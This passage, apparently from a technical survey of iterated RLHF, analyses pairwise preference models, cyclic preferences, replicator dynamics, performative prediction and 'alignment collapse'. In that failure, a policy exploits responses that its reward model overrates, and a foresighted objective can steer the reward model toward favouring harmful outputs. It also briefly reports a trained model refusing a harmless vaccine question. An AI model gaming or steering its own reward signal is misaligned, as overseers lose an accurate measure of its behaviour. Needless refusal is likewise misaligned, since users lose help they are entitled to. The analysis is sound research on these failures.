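A single score summarises how a response does against all the responses it is compared with, so it depends on which responses those are. Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a pairwise preference model, a network that takes the prompt and both responses and predicts P(y ≻ z | x). The best prediction for each pair is the true probability, and comparing a pair more often increases its weight in the loss without changing that prediction. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, policies that produce the same responses at different frequencies therefore lead to the same preference model, and developers can extend the model with new comparisons instead of relearning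 it each round.

Pairwise models often predict preferences better than reward models. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained one of each from the same starting network, Llama 3 8B, on the same data. On reasoning questions in a standard benchmark, the pairwise model was right 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. On chat and safety questions, their accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. This is weak evidence that real preferences are intransitive, because the gain is concentrated in reasoning, where a correct solution should beat a wrong one whatever else people compare. The pairwise model may do better there because seeing both solutions together makes mistakes easier to find.

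Pairwise models cost more to use. Ranking 100 responses takes 100 scores from a reward model, but a pairwise model has to judge 4,950 pairs. Its prediction can also depend on which response comes first in the input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, offer a cheaper alternative that gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the smallest version, response y has two numbers, (a, b), response z has (c, d), and the log-odds that y beats z are

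ad − bc.

If b and d both equal 1, this is a − c, the Bradley-Terry formula. But three pairs of numbers can also form a cycle in which each response beats the next 75% of the time. This happens when the pairs, drawn as arrows on a plane, have length 1.13 and point 120 degrees apart. On cyclic preferences constructed by the researchers, their model was almost perfectly accurate, while the Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

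Two numbers per response are still not always enough. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested data in which one response beats three others that form a cycle, and the two-number model failed to learn the cycle. Each response's two numbers define an arrow in the plane, and one arrow beats another if the other lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. If one response beats the other three, their arrows must therefore all lie in the same half of the plane, where they cannot form a cycle. Because the model cannot fit all these preferences, its best fit again depends on which pairs people compare.

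Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a pairwise model learned from finite data may still depend on the policy, because it will be most accurate where there are the most comparisons. Ye and colleagues expect such a model to be accurate only near its training data, and warn that optimising hard against it leads to overoptimisation, as with an ordinary reward model. They report an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma model, so a dataset from one would contain almost nothing that the other is likely to write.

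Statistical theory suggests that preference probabilities are hardest to estimate where pairwise models would be most useful. Shah and colleagues prove that if strong stochastic transitivity holds, one can estimate a full table of these probabilities almost as efficiently as under the Bradley-Terry model. Under weaker forms of transitivity, no method does much better in the worst case than is possible without any assumptions.

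Even a perfect preference model can't give the policy a reward until someone chooses an opponent to compare its responses against. If the opponent is fixed, each response has a fixed score, which is its win rate against that opponent. In the example, if the opponent is always the base policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), B has the highest score in every round, and training never finds A. If the opponent is the current policy, the reward changes as the policy changes, as the Bradley-Terry scores did, but a fixed table of preferences now determines every change.

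Munos and colleagues therefore aim for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Without a KL penalty, that policy in the example always answers A. In a test on summaries, they used a pairwise model to train one policy against a mixture of itself and the base policy, and trained another with an ordinary reward model. A large language model judge preferred the first policy's summaries about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the two learned models may differ in quality.

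The choice of objective matters even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues describe three responses with true rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2. One policy gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, for an average reward of 0.73. Another policy always gives the third response, for an average of 0.69, yet it wins 50.5% of comparisons between the two policies. If training could choose only between these two, maximising average reward would select the first policy and maximising win rate would select the second policy, even though every judge's preferences stayed fixed.

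## Whether repeated retraining settles or cycles

Retraining can settle even when the reward model's scores depend on the policy. In the example where A beats both other responses, A and B changed places once, and A stayed in front after further retraining. Cyclic preferences are a harder case because every response loses to some other response. Whether retraining then settles depends on the KL penalty, the penalty's reference policy, and the comparisons used to train the reward model.

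### The policy as a population

An equation that biologists use for frequency-dependent selection also describes a policy in training. Think of each response as a type, and of its probability as that type's share of the population. Suppose an update multiplies each probability by the exponential of the response's score s(y), scaled by a step size η, and then normalises:

π_new(y) = π(y) · exp(η · s(y)) / Z.

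This is the closed form with the previous policy in place of the base policy and η = 1/β. If η is small, the probability of y changes by about

η · π(y) · (s(y) − s̄),

where s̄ is the policy's average score. Evolutionary theorists call this the replicator equation. Responses that score above the average become more common, and the others become rarer.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the replicator equation as the limit of standard learning rules as their steps become very small. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the equation for natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how far it changes the policy's probabilities. Ordinary gradient ascent instead gives a modified version of the equation, in which the probabilities of rare responses change more slowly.

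Suppose the score is the win rate against the policy. Every comparison between two of the policy's own responses has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate is always one half, however good the responses are. Similarly, in the theory of Metz and colleagues, the growth rate of an established population is always zero, so the average cannot show progress in either case.

### Three responses in a cycle

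Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Against responses sampled from the policy, A's win rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, B's is 0.35 and C's is 0.59. C has the highest win rate, even though it is the rarest response, because it usually beats A, the most common one.

One update with η = 1 gives the probabilities 0.634, 0.257 and 0.109. The new policy beats the old one 50.9% of the time. When its responses then compete with one another, the average win rate falls back to 50%. In Price's equation, the selection term is +0.009 and the transmission term is −0.009, and they cancel at every later update too.

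For the same policy, the initial changes depend on the learning rule. Under the replicator equation, the three probabilities initially change at rates of +0.036, −0.045 and +0.009. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the rates are +0.016, −0.016 and 0, so C does not gain at first, although it has the highest score.

With very small steps, the policy circles the uniform policy forever. The three win rates always add up to 1.5, so the growth rates of the three probabilities add up to zero and the product of the probabilities never changes. That product starts at 0.018, so the policy can't reach the uniform policy, where the product is 0.037. Larger steps reduce the product, so the policy spirals outwards.

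Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a simulated four-legged robot on cyclic preferences. Each final position lost to positions in the slice of the plane just ahead of it, so no direction beat all the others. Within a slice, the position farther from the centre won. The robot's reward was its win rate against its own recent behaviour, and its final position moved in full circles during training.

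### Full retraining from a uniform base policy

Iterated RLHF usually takes bigger steps than this. Developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons from the latest policy and, in the ideal case, train to the exact optimum relative to a fixed base policy. The following calculation for the 80% cycle is new and assumes a uniform base policy and unlimited comparisons.

If the comparisons come from the uniform policy, all three win rates are one half and the scores are equal, so training returns the uniform policy. The uniform policy is therefore a stable point, meaning that retraining on its own data reproduces it. This is true for every β, but it does not imply that the process returns there after a disturbance, such as a noisy batch of comparisons.

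Let a, b and c be the small amounts by which the probabilities of A, B and C exceed one third. A's win rate exceeds one half by 0.3(b − c). As the fit reproduces win rates and the logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero, A's score is about four times that, or 1.2(b − c). The closed form turns a small score r into a change in probability of r/(3β), so the next deviation of A is

a′ = (0.4/β) · (b − c),

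and the same holds for B and C in turn. Applying the rule twice, and using a + b + c = 0, gives a″ = −(0.48/β²) · a. Two rounds reverse the deviation and multiply its size by 0.48/β², so one round multiplies it by √0.48/β, or about 0.69/β. If β is above 0.69, deviations shrink. If it is below, they grow.

Far from the uniform policy, the fit needs a numerical solution. For each pair, the best-fitting probability falls short of 0.8 by an amount proportional to the probability of the third response, which leaves a single number to solve for. Starting with comparisons from the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the probabilities of A, B and C in per cent are:

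| Round | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 10 |
| 1 | 39, 16, 45 | 41, 7, 53 |
| 2 | 23, 34, 43 | 7, 33, 59 |
| 3 | 30, 42, 28 | 10, 79, 10 |
| 4 | 39, 33, 28 | 84, 14, 2 |
| 5 | 35, 29, 36 | 17, 1, 82 |
| 6 | 31, 34, 36 | 1, 78, 21 |

At β = 1 the policy is within three percentage points of uniform after six rounds. At β = 0.5 the policy's most probable option changes from C to B to A and back to C, although the judges and their preferences never change.

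If each response beats the next with probability ½ + m, the threshold for β is about 2.3m. At the penalty weight of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a cycle in which each response beats the next 50.05% of the time would keep the policy moving if training reached the optimum. Their training stopped far short of the optimum, so the threshold is a poor guide to such a run.

A weak penalty can also stop the cycle by removing the comparisons that drive it. Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy almost always answers A. The fitted reward model scores C above A by log 4, about 1.4, so the next policy answers A about once in a million prompts and B far less often. Almost every later comparison is then between C and itself, so people almost never get to choose B over C, and the policy stays on C. This may be why an iterated reward model typically ended on a single response in another test by Swamy and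 colleagues, where three groups of judges had consistent preferences that formed a cycle when combined.

### Published results on the same feedback loop

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO whose exact solution uses raw win rates as scores. For the 80% cycle, their condition implies that the uniform policy is unstable when the KL weight is below 0.17. This threshold is a quarter of the 0.69 above, because Bradley-Terry scores change four times as fast as the win rate when it is near one half.

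They also prove that the process converges from any starting policy when the penalty is strong enough, which in this example means a KL weight above 0.26. Between 0.17 and 0.26, small disturbances die out, but the theorem does not cover large ones.

The model has two further settings, which control the share of compared responses that comes from the current policy rather than a fixed source, and how far the reference policy in the KL penalty follows the current policy. When these settings are applied to Bradley-Terry scores, the threshold of 0.69 falls to 0.35 if half of the responses come from a fixed uniform source, and rises to 0.80 if the reference is an even blend, in log probabilities, of the base policy and the previous policy. If the reference is the previous policy itself, no β is large enough to stop deviations from growing, although at β = 10 they grow by only 0.2% a round.

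Chen, He and colleagues then iterated their formula, without a language model, for 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This gave 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 that satisfied strong transitivity. On the cyclic sets, the policy fluctuated more when the penalty was weaker or when the reference followed the policy more closely. Judging each pair on a randomly chosen quality makes cycles more likely, so the 118 cases are not an estimate of how often people's preferences cycle.

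On the transitive sets the policy settled, but it often lost most of the responses that the base policy could give. If the reference follows the policy completely, each round increases the best response's advantage until it has all the probability.

### Pooling and partial steps

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds calms the cycle. The calculation is again new, and it assumes equal numbers of comparisons per round. Near the uniform policy, the pooled fit depends on the average of all the policies that supplied data. When the nth batch joins the pool, this average moves 1/n of the way towards the newest policy. Its distance from uniform is multiplied by

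√((1 − 1/n)² + 0.48/(β²n²)).

This factor is below 1 once n exceeds (1 + 0.48/β²)/2, so small deviations eventually die out for any β. At β = 0.5 they shrink from the first retraining onwards, whereas with only the newest data they would grow by 39% a round.

At β = 0.1 the guarantee is much weaker. The factor stays above 1 until the pool holds 25 rounds, and few developers would run that many. By then a deviation would have grown about 120-fold, so one of 0.1 percentage points would have become 12 points, which is too large for the approximation to hold.

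Pooling resembles fictitious play, which Munos and colleagues describe. In this old method for solving games, a player chooses the best response at each step to the mixture of everything the opponent has played so far. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, that mixture converges to an equilibrium, even though the latest choice may keep switching. In the three-response example, adding a KL penalty makes the latest policy settle too, because the policy then changes smoothly with the mixture.

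Smaller steps have the same effect as pooling. Suppose each round moves the policy only a fraction f of the way from the previous policy to the new optimum, again in log probabilities. Near uniform, each round then multiplies the deviation by √((1 − f)² + 0.48f²/β²). At β = 0.5, going halfway gives a factor of 0.85, while going all the way gives 1.39. At β = 0.1, the deviation shrinks only if f is below about 4%. Updating the reward model continuously may therefore be more stable than updating it in separate rounds, as long as the policy is still pulled toward the fixed base policy.

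### A reward for being common

Frequency dependence can also drive a policy straight to an end point. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model without labels by sampling answers to a problem and rewarding those that agree with the majority. In the simplest version, an answer's score is the probability that another sample matches it, so the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

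The most common answer always has the highest score, so it becomes more common. The average score, which is the chance that two samples agree, rises throughout. This average is a fixed policy score in the sense defined earlier, although each answer's score changes with the policy. Training ends with all the probability on the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not it is correct.

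Hwang and Hwang add a term that pulls the policy towards the uniform one, with a coefficient that sets its strength. They prove that training then increases another fixed function and always settles. With ten possible answers, only policies that clearly favour one answer are stable when the coefficient is below 0.1, and only the uniform policy is stable when it is above 0.28. In between, the outcome depends on the starting policy. On 500 mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented the collapse and kept more correct answers among a language model's samples, but it made the model less accurate when it had only one attempt.

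Game theorists call a game with such a function a potential game, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists potential games among the cases where repeated best replies converge. The three-response cycle has no such function, so whether retraining settles depends on the form of the frequency dependence as well as its strength.

### Equilibrium as the target

When no response beats all the others, there may be no best policy. Several methods aim instead for the unbeaten policy described earlier, the Nash equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues call it the minimax winner, a term from voting theory. In the cycle, it is the uniform policy. A minimax winner always exists, and if a single reward function explains people's preferences, it is the policy that maximises that reward.

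With a KL penalty, Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*) / β),

where P(y ≻ π*) is the win rate of y against π*. This is also the definition of a stable point for retraining with raw win rates as scores. Such retraining can only settle at the equilibrium, and a policy that cycles keeps overshooting it.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids the overshoot with two changes. At each step it blends the current policy with the base policy, in log probabilities, giving the base policy a weight of ηβ. It then raises the probability of responses according to their win rate against the blend instead of the current policy. Each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 1 − ηβ and adds an error of at most 2η². As η shrinks, the error disappears faster than the pull does. With η = 2/(β(t + 2)) at step t, the policy after T steps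 satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T + 1)).

The bound reaches 0.01 after 800 steps at β = 1 and after 80,000 steps at β = 0.1. The guarantee covers the latest policy, so there is no need to store earlier ones. It assumes exact preference probabilities and a separate adjustable probability for every response. The preference probabilities stay fixed and nobody collects new comparisons between steps, so the steps are not equivalent to rounds of iterated RLHF.

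Munos and colleagues compared training opponents on a summarization task. A policy trained against a blend of itself and the base policy, with a weight of one eighth on the base policy, won 59% of comparisons with a policy trained only against itself. A policy trained only against the base policy won 21% of its comparisons with the self-trained one. A language model judged the comparisons, and the researchers did not tune the training settings for each method.

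Swamy and colleagues use the replicator-style update, with each response's win rate against the current policy as its reward. They call this a "policy-dependent reward model". They prove that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the minimax winner as training continues. The latest policy may still keep circling. In the table above, the six retrained policies at β = 0.5 average 27%, 35% and 38%, which is closer to uniform than any one of them. Storing and running an average over many large networks takes a lot of memory and compute, and the practical version of the method returns the single policy that does best on validation data.

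Other algorithms have convergence guarantees for the latest policy without a KL penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves fast convergence for an "optimistic" form of the multiplicative update if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The equilibrium of the three-response cycle meets this condition, but one that always gives the same response does not.

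Ye and colleagues also aim for the equilibrium with a KL penalty, but they treat the preference probabilities as unknown. They seek a main policy that scores within a chosen margin of the equilibrium value against its strongest opponent. A second policy, the "enhancer", helps the main one learn. They note that if the payoff were the log-odds of winning instead of the probability, the game would split into two separate reward-maximisation problems under Bradley-Terry preferences, and the familiar form of RLHF would be a special case.

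*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes theoretical results as comparatively scarce for online learning, where the learner has to learn the game while playing it. The paper's explanation is that the learner can discover preferences only through costly queries, which it has to choose. A developer who collects new human comparisons in each round is in this situation.

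### Where the comparison with selection breaks down

Under selection, the next generation descends from the present one, so a type that does better than average becomes more common. When retraining restarts from the base policy, the old policy influences the new one only through the comparisons it supplied, so a better-than-average response can become less common. For example, A has an above-average win rate in the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The update that continues from this policy raises A's share from 60% to 63%, but retraining from the uniform base policy at β = 1 cuts it to 39%.

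Some of the iterative methods that *SIRI* describes fine-tune the original base model again in every iteration. Iterative DPO instead typically uses each round's policy as the reference for the next, so each round inherits from the one before. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that this also passes on any distortion caused by noisy preferences.

The replicator equation depends only on the present mix of types. A reward model fitted to pooled data scores responses against the average of all earlier policies, including responses that the current policy no longer gives. The robot experiment used a shorter history, computing the win rate against a queue of recent attempts, typically 10 to 100.

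A fixed comparison set removes frequency dependence because each response keeps the same win rate. Suppose people always compare new responses with reference responses from the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). C has the highest score in every round, and with a weak penalty the policy settles on C. People would prefer B to C 80% of the time, but B's score remains low because most reference responses are A, which beats B. This stability comes from the choice of reference responses and doesn't show that people would prefer the result to the alternatives.

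Developers choose where each round starts, how much old data the reward model sees, and what people compare. Changing these choices can turn a cycle into a steady policy, even with the same judges and preferences. This makes retraining more like plant breeding, where the breeder can return to stored seed, than like natural selection in a wild population, where nobody decides how strongly fitness depends on the mix of types. However, these choices alone cannot create a cycle. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model can represent them, and the base policy is fixed, the second round reproduces the first, up to sampling error.

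In the replicator equation, each type grows or shrinks separately according to its own score. A policy network shares parameters across responses, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of similar responses, including responses to other prompts. Hwang and Hwang prove that if a network can adjust every response's logit independently, training leaves the same policies unchanged as it would with separate probabilities, but the stability of those policies carries over only in certain cases. A language model has far too many possible responses to adjust each logit independently.

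In the arithmetic experiment of Soubki and colleagues, the model's growing tendency to follow suggestions also appeared on a separate set of 512 problems that training had never rewarded. Price's equation still tracked the change closely, because it uses the actual ratio of new to old probability, measured from the network before and after each update. The replicator equation relies on the stronger assumption that this ratio depends only on a response's own score and the average. If A, B and C were styles that occur in answers to many prompts, a shared network might switch style on all the prompts at roughly the same time, whereas separate types would cycle prompt by prompt.

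## Policies that influence their next reward model

Ordinary training raises the policy's score under the current reward model and ignores how the policy's responses will affect the next one. Training that accounted for this effect could lead to a different policy, and research on prediction has precise terms for the difference.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and distinguish two kinds of solution:

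- A stable model θ_S has the lowest loss of any model on D(θ_S), the data that it produces itself.
- An optimal model θ_O has the lowest loss when each model θ is scored on its own data, D(θ).

A model is stable, in the sense used earlier, if retraining it on its own data returns the same model. Another model might still do better on the different data it would produce.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how a stable model can differ from an optimal one. A model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a higher prediction makes heads more likely. At θ = 0.25 the model predicts 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time, which makes the model stable. At θ = 1/3 it predicts 83% but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Yet the second model is optimal, with an average squared error of 0.183 against 0.188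 for the stable model, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), splits such a change in loss into learning and steering. Learning is the change in loss on the present data, and steering is the further change when the new model shifts the data. Going from the stable model to the optimal one raises the coin model's loss by 0.007 through learning and lowers it by 0.011 through steering.

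Retraining involves only learning. In the coin example, it replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, so starting from 0 it gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches 0.25. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the model in use is always out of date during retraining, since each deployment shifts the data again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at or above a fixed positive rate in every direction. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge, as with cyclic preferences.

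They also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) found that a stable model can still have the highest loss of any available model. In one instance of its counterexample, a model is a number θ between −1 and 1, deploying it makes every data point z equal to 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. The best model for given data is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and θ converges to 0. But a model's loss on its own data is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst model available.

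Better online learning does not remove the problem. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), any online algorithm whose regret on the incoming data grows more slowly than the number of rounds converges to stability, no matter how the data depend on the model. Such an algorithm may still not reach the optimum.

The hawk-dove game has the same structure. The all-dove population has the highest mean payoff, but selection leads away from it. If p is the share of hawks, the slope of the mean payoff with respect to p is −4p. This slope is the sum of the hawks' payoff advantage over doves, 1 − 2p, and the effect of more hawks on everyone's payoff, −1 − 2p. Selection depends only on the hawks' advantage.

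### The policy's full objective

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, apply this reasoning to a policy and its reward model. They treat the two as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, leads. The reward model follows by taking the parameters φ*(θ) that best fit people's judgments of the policy's responses. (This φ is unrelated to the biologists' function.) The policy's full objective is

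F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)),

where J is the usual average score minus the KL penalty. If the judges do not change, F is a fixed function of the policy, even though the reward model inside it changes whenever the policy does.

The chain rule splits the slope of F into two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The first part of the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. The second part, the steering term, multiplies the effect of the policy on the reward model's parameters by the effect of those parameters on the policy's average score. Ordinary iterated RLHF omits the steering term.

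Gauthier and colleagues rewrite the steering term using influence functions, a tool from statistics that measures how much one data point affects a fitted model. The influence of a response is

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y).

Here ℓ(x, y) is the reward model's loss on that response, and −∇ℓ is the direction in which the parameters would move to reduce it. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. Multiplying −∇ℓ by the inverse of H shows how far the parameters would shift if the response had slightly more weight.

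Let ḡ be the average, over the policy's responses, of the slope of the score with respect to the parameters. Then the full gradient is an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y).

The added product is the rate at which the policy's average score would change if this response became more common in the reward model's training data. For pairwise comparisons, the formula also averages the influence over the responses that this one is compared with.

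Without this correction, a policy can move towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses can leave the error in place or reinforce it. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse.

### A reward model with one parameter

The following example is new and shows the two gradients pulling in opposite directions. A policy can give response 1, whose true value is 1, or response 3, whose true value is 0. People rate single responses accurately. The reward model can only score a response as φ times its number, so the scores are φ and 3φ. If a share q of the outputs is response 3, the least-squares fit is

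φ = (1 − q) / (1 + 8q).

This is positive whenever the policy ever gives response 1, so response 3 always scores higher.

| Share of response 3 | Score of response 1 | Score of response 3 | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a KL penalty, ordinary training increases q in every round until the policy always gives the worthless response (q = 1). Each refit of the reward model lowers both responses' scores but never reverses their order. At q = 1 both scores are zero, so training does not lower q.

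The full objective is the average score after refitting,

F(q) = (1 − q)(1 + 2q) / (1 + 8q),

which falls steadily from 1 to 0 and is highest at q = 0. There, the ordinary part of its slope is +2 and the steering part is −9.

Applying the influence formula to each response gives the same answer. At q = 0.1, the average number ḡ is 1.2 and H is 1.8. The corrected reward is the score plus ḡ times the influence. Response 1 has a score of 0.5 and an influence of 0.28, so its corrected reward is 0.83. Response 3 has a score of 1.5 and an influence of −2.5, so its corrected reward is −1.5. The order reverses because more examples of response 3 would lower φ, which would lower every score the policy earns.

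A KL penalty reduces the error but does not remove it. If the base policy gives each response half the time and β = 0.5, ordinary retraining settles on a policy that gives response 3 about 58% of the time. Training on the true values would reduce that to 12%. The full objective would overcorrect, pushing it below one in a million, because even rare examples of response 3 lower φ so much.

The example also depends on how people give feedback. If they compared the two responses directly and preferred response 1, the fitted φ would be negative and the policy would improve immediately. The failure still occurs if people compare each response only with a reference response. Suppose the reference has number 0 and true reward 0, and responses 1 and 3 have true rewards of 1 and 0.5. People prefer both to the reference more often than not, so φ is positive and response 3 scores three times as high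 as response 1, even though response 3 is worse.

### When the full objective is a good target

According to Gauthier and colleagues, a policy that maximised the full objective would be self-correcting, because the steering term would lower the reward of overrated responses and raise that of underrated ones. This holds in the example above, but F measures the reward model's scores, which can differ from true value.

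They agree exactly in one important case. Suppose people rate single responses, the reward model includes an adjustable constant, and developers fit it by least squares without penalising large parameters. The errors then average to zero over the policy's responses, so the average score equals the average true value for every policy. F is therefore the true objective, however crude the rest of the reward model is. Ordinary training can still go wrong, because the reward model may rank individual responses in the wrong order.

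Without that constant, foresight can lead to a worse policy. Suppose a good response is numbered +1 and has a true value of 1, while a harmful one is numbered −1 and has a true value of −4. Their scores are φ and −φ, and if a share q of outputs is harmful, the fit gives φ = 1 + 3q. The good response always scores higher, so ordinary training correctly ends at q = 0. But the full objective is (1 + 3q)(1 − 2q), which peaks at q = 1/12. A policy that maximised it would give the harmful response about 8% of the time, because those examples raise the good response's score from 1 to 1.25. The average score would rise from 1 to 1.04, while the average true value would fall from 1 to 0.58.

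Pairwise comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward model's scores. This does not matter for ordinary training, but in the full objective the zero point can vary with the policy, so its gradient with respect to the policy becomes part of the steering term. Something else, such as a penalty on large parameters or a fixed score for a reference response, has to fix the zero point, and that choice affects which policy is best.

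### Other orders of play

Other researchers have cast RLHF as a leader-follower game with different players or a different order. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes the reward model the leader. A designer chooses the reward parameters, the policy is optimized for them, and the designer evaluates the parameters using human comparisons of that policy's outputs. The gradient includes the effect of the reward parameters on the policy, and therefore on the comparisons. On simulated robot tasks, the algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples.

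Taken literally, this objective can favour a worse reward model. Suppose a good answer beats a bad one 99% of the time, the base policy gives each half the time, and β = 1. The correct score gap of 4.6 produces a policy that gives the good answer 99% of the time. Almost every comparison is then between two equally good answers, so its outcome is unpredictable, and the average loss is 0.68. A score gap of only 1 produces a policy that gives the good answer 73% of the time. More of its comparisons pair a good answer with a bad one, which makes them easier to predict, and the average loss is 0.55. The general formulation in *PARL* allows other evaluation rewards and a penalty on the reward parameters, which could counter this tendency.

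*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* also makes the designer of the reward model the leader, and treats reward hacking as the follower exploiting the leader's badly specified commitment. It explains that adversarial training is a sequential game if one player trains to convergence before each update of the other, and a simultaneous game if both update at the same rate. The two games can have different solutions. Gauthier and colleagues' order therefore suits a reward model that developers refit almost fully between small policy updates. The reverse order fits better when the policy trains for a long time against a frozen reward model, as in separate rounds.

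*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses no reward model. Its leader and follower are both policies, and the follower responds to what the leader has committed to. The method optimises pairwise preferences directly, without assuming that they are transitive.

### Tests of a corrected objective

Gauthier and colleagues add an estimate of the steering term to the reward and call the method foresighted policy optimisation. The exact term needs the inverse of H, which is impractical to compute for a large network. Their "relaxed" version ignores H and replaces the average slope ḡ with the slope for the response itself. When people rate single responses, the correction becomes

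−(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²,

where U is the true value. It lowers the reward of any overrated response, most of all where the reward model is easiest to change. That differs from the exact term in an important way. In the example with the harmful response, the exact term adds 3 to the harmful response's reward at q = 0, and the relaxed version subtracts 3. The approximation is safer there because it departs from the full objective.

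U is unknown in practice, so a "lookahead" version estimates the reward model's error from its latest change. If a refit lowered a response's score from 2.0 to 1.4, the earlier score was probably too high, and the correction is −0.6 times an adjustable weight.

The first main test used a policy that chooses a point in ten dimensions. The true value had a sharp peak, and the reward model was a small network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 latest samples. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training approached the peak and then drifted away, while the relaxed version converged to it. This pattern held across five random seeds. The relaxed version had access to the true value, so the test shows what a correct error signal can achieve.

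A proof accompanying a simpler experiment with a linear reward model shows how retraining can fail to correct an error. The reward is w · y, where y is the policy's action and w is a list of weights, and a quadratic penalty discourages large actions. The highest-scoring action is then a multiple of w. Retraining on that single action can only add a multiple of it to w, so w changes length but never direction. If w starts out pointing the wrong way, further rounds don't correct it, and the policy overshoots even the best point on that line. The proof assumes that the policy always gives the highest-scoring action. A policy whose actions varied would produce data about other directions.

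The language-model test started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short answers to one prompt, and the method trained it on the highest-scoring answer. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the "true" preferences by favouring text to which it assigned higher probability. Qwen3.5-9B, another language model, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

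| Comparison with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed version, given true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead version, not given them | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

If the lookahead version were no better than ordinary training, it would have had about a 3% chance of winning so many of the untied comparisons. Nearly half of its comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win lowers its win rate to 52.5%. The three models scored about the same on general-knowledge tests.

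The relaxed version's larger advantage may come from extra labels rather than foresight. It used the frozen judge's preferences on all eight candidates in every round, whereas ordinary training used the judge's preference only for the chosen answer. Giving ordinary training the same extra labels would separate the two explanations. Some of the difference may also come from caution. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the relaxed model declined to answer, while the other two correctly said that none do.

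The comparisons leave out the model before training, so they show that the corrections helped but not that ordinary training made the model worse, which is what "collapse" implies. The training preferences were also not directly related to truthfulness, and the judges in both training and the final test were AI models.

The theory assumes strong convexity, which guarantees that each policy has exactly one best-fitting reward model, but neural networks don't generally have this property. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 points during a run of the ten-dimensional test, and the condition failed at every one. The corrections computed with and without H still pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. That comparison did not cover the replacement of ḡ, the step that changes the sign in the example with the harmful response.

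### Why retraining narrows errors in some studies

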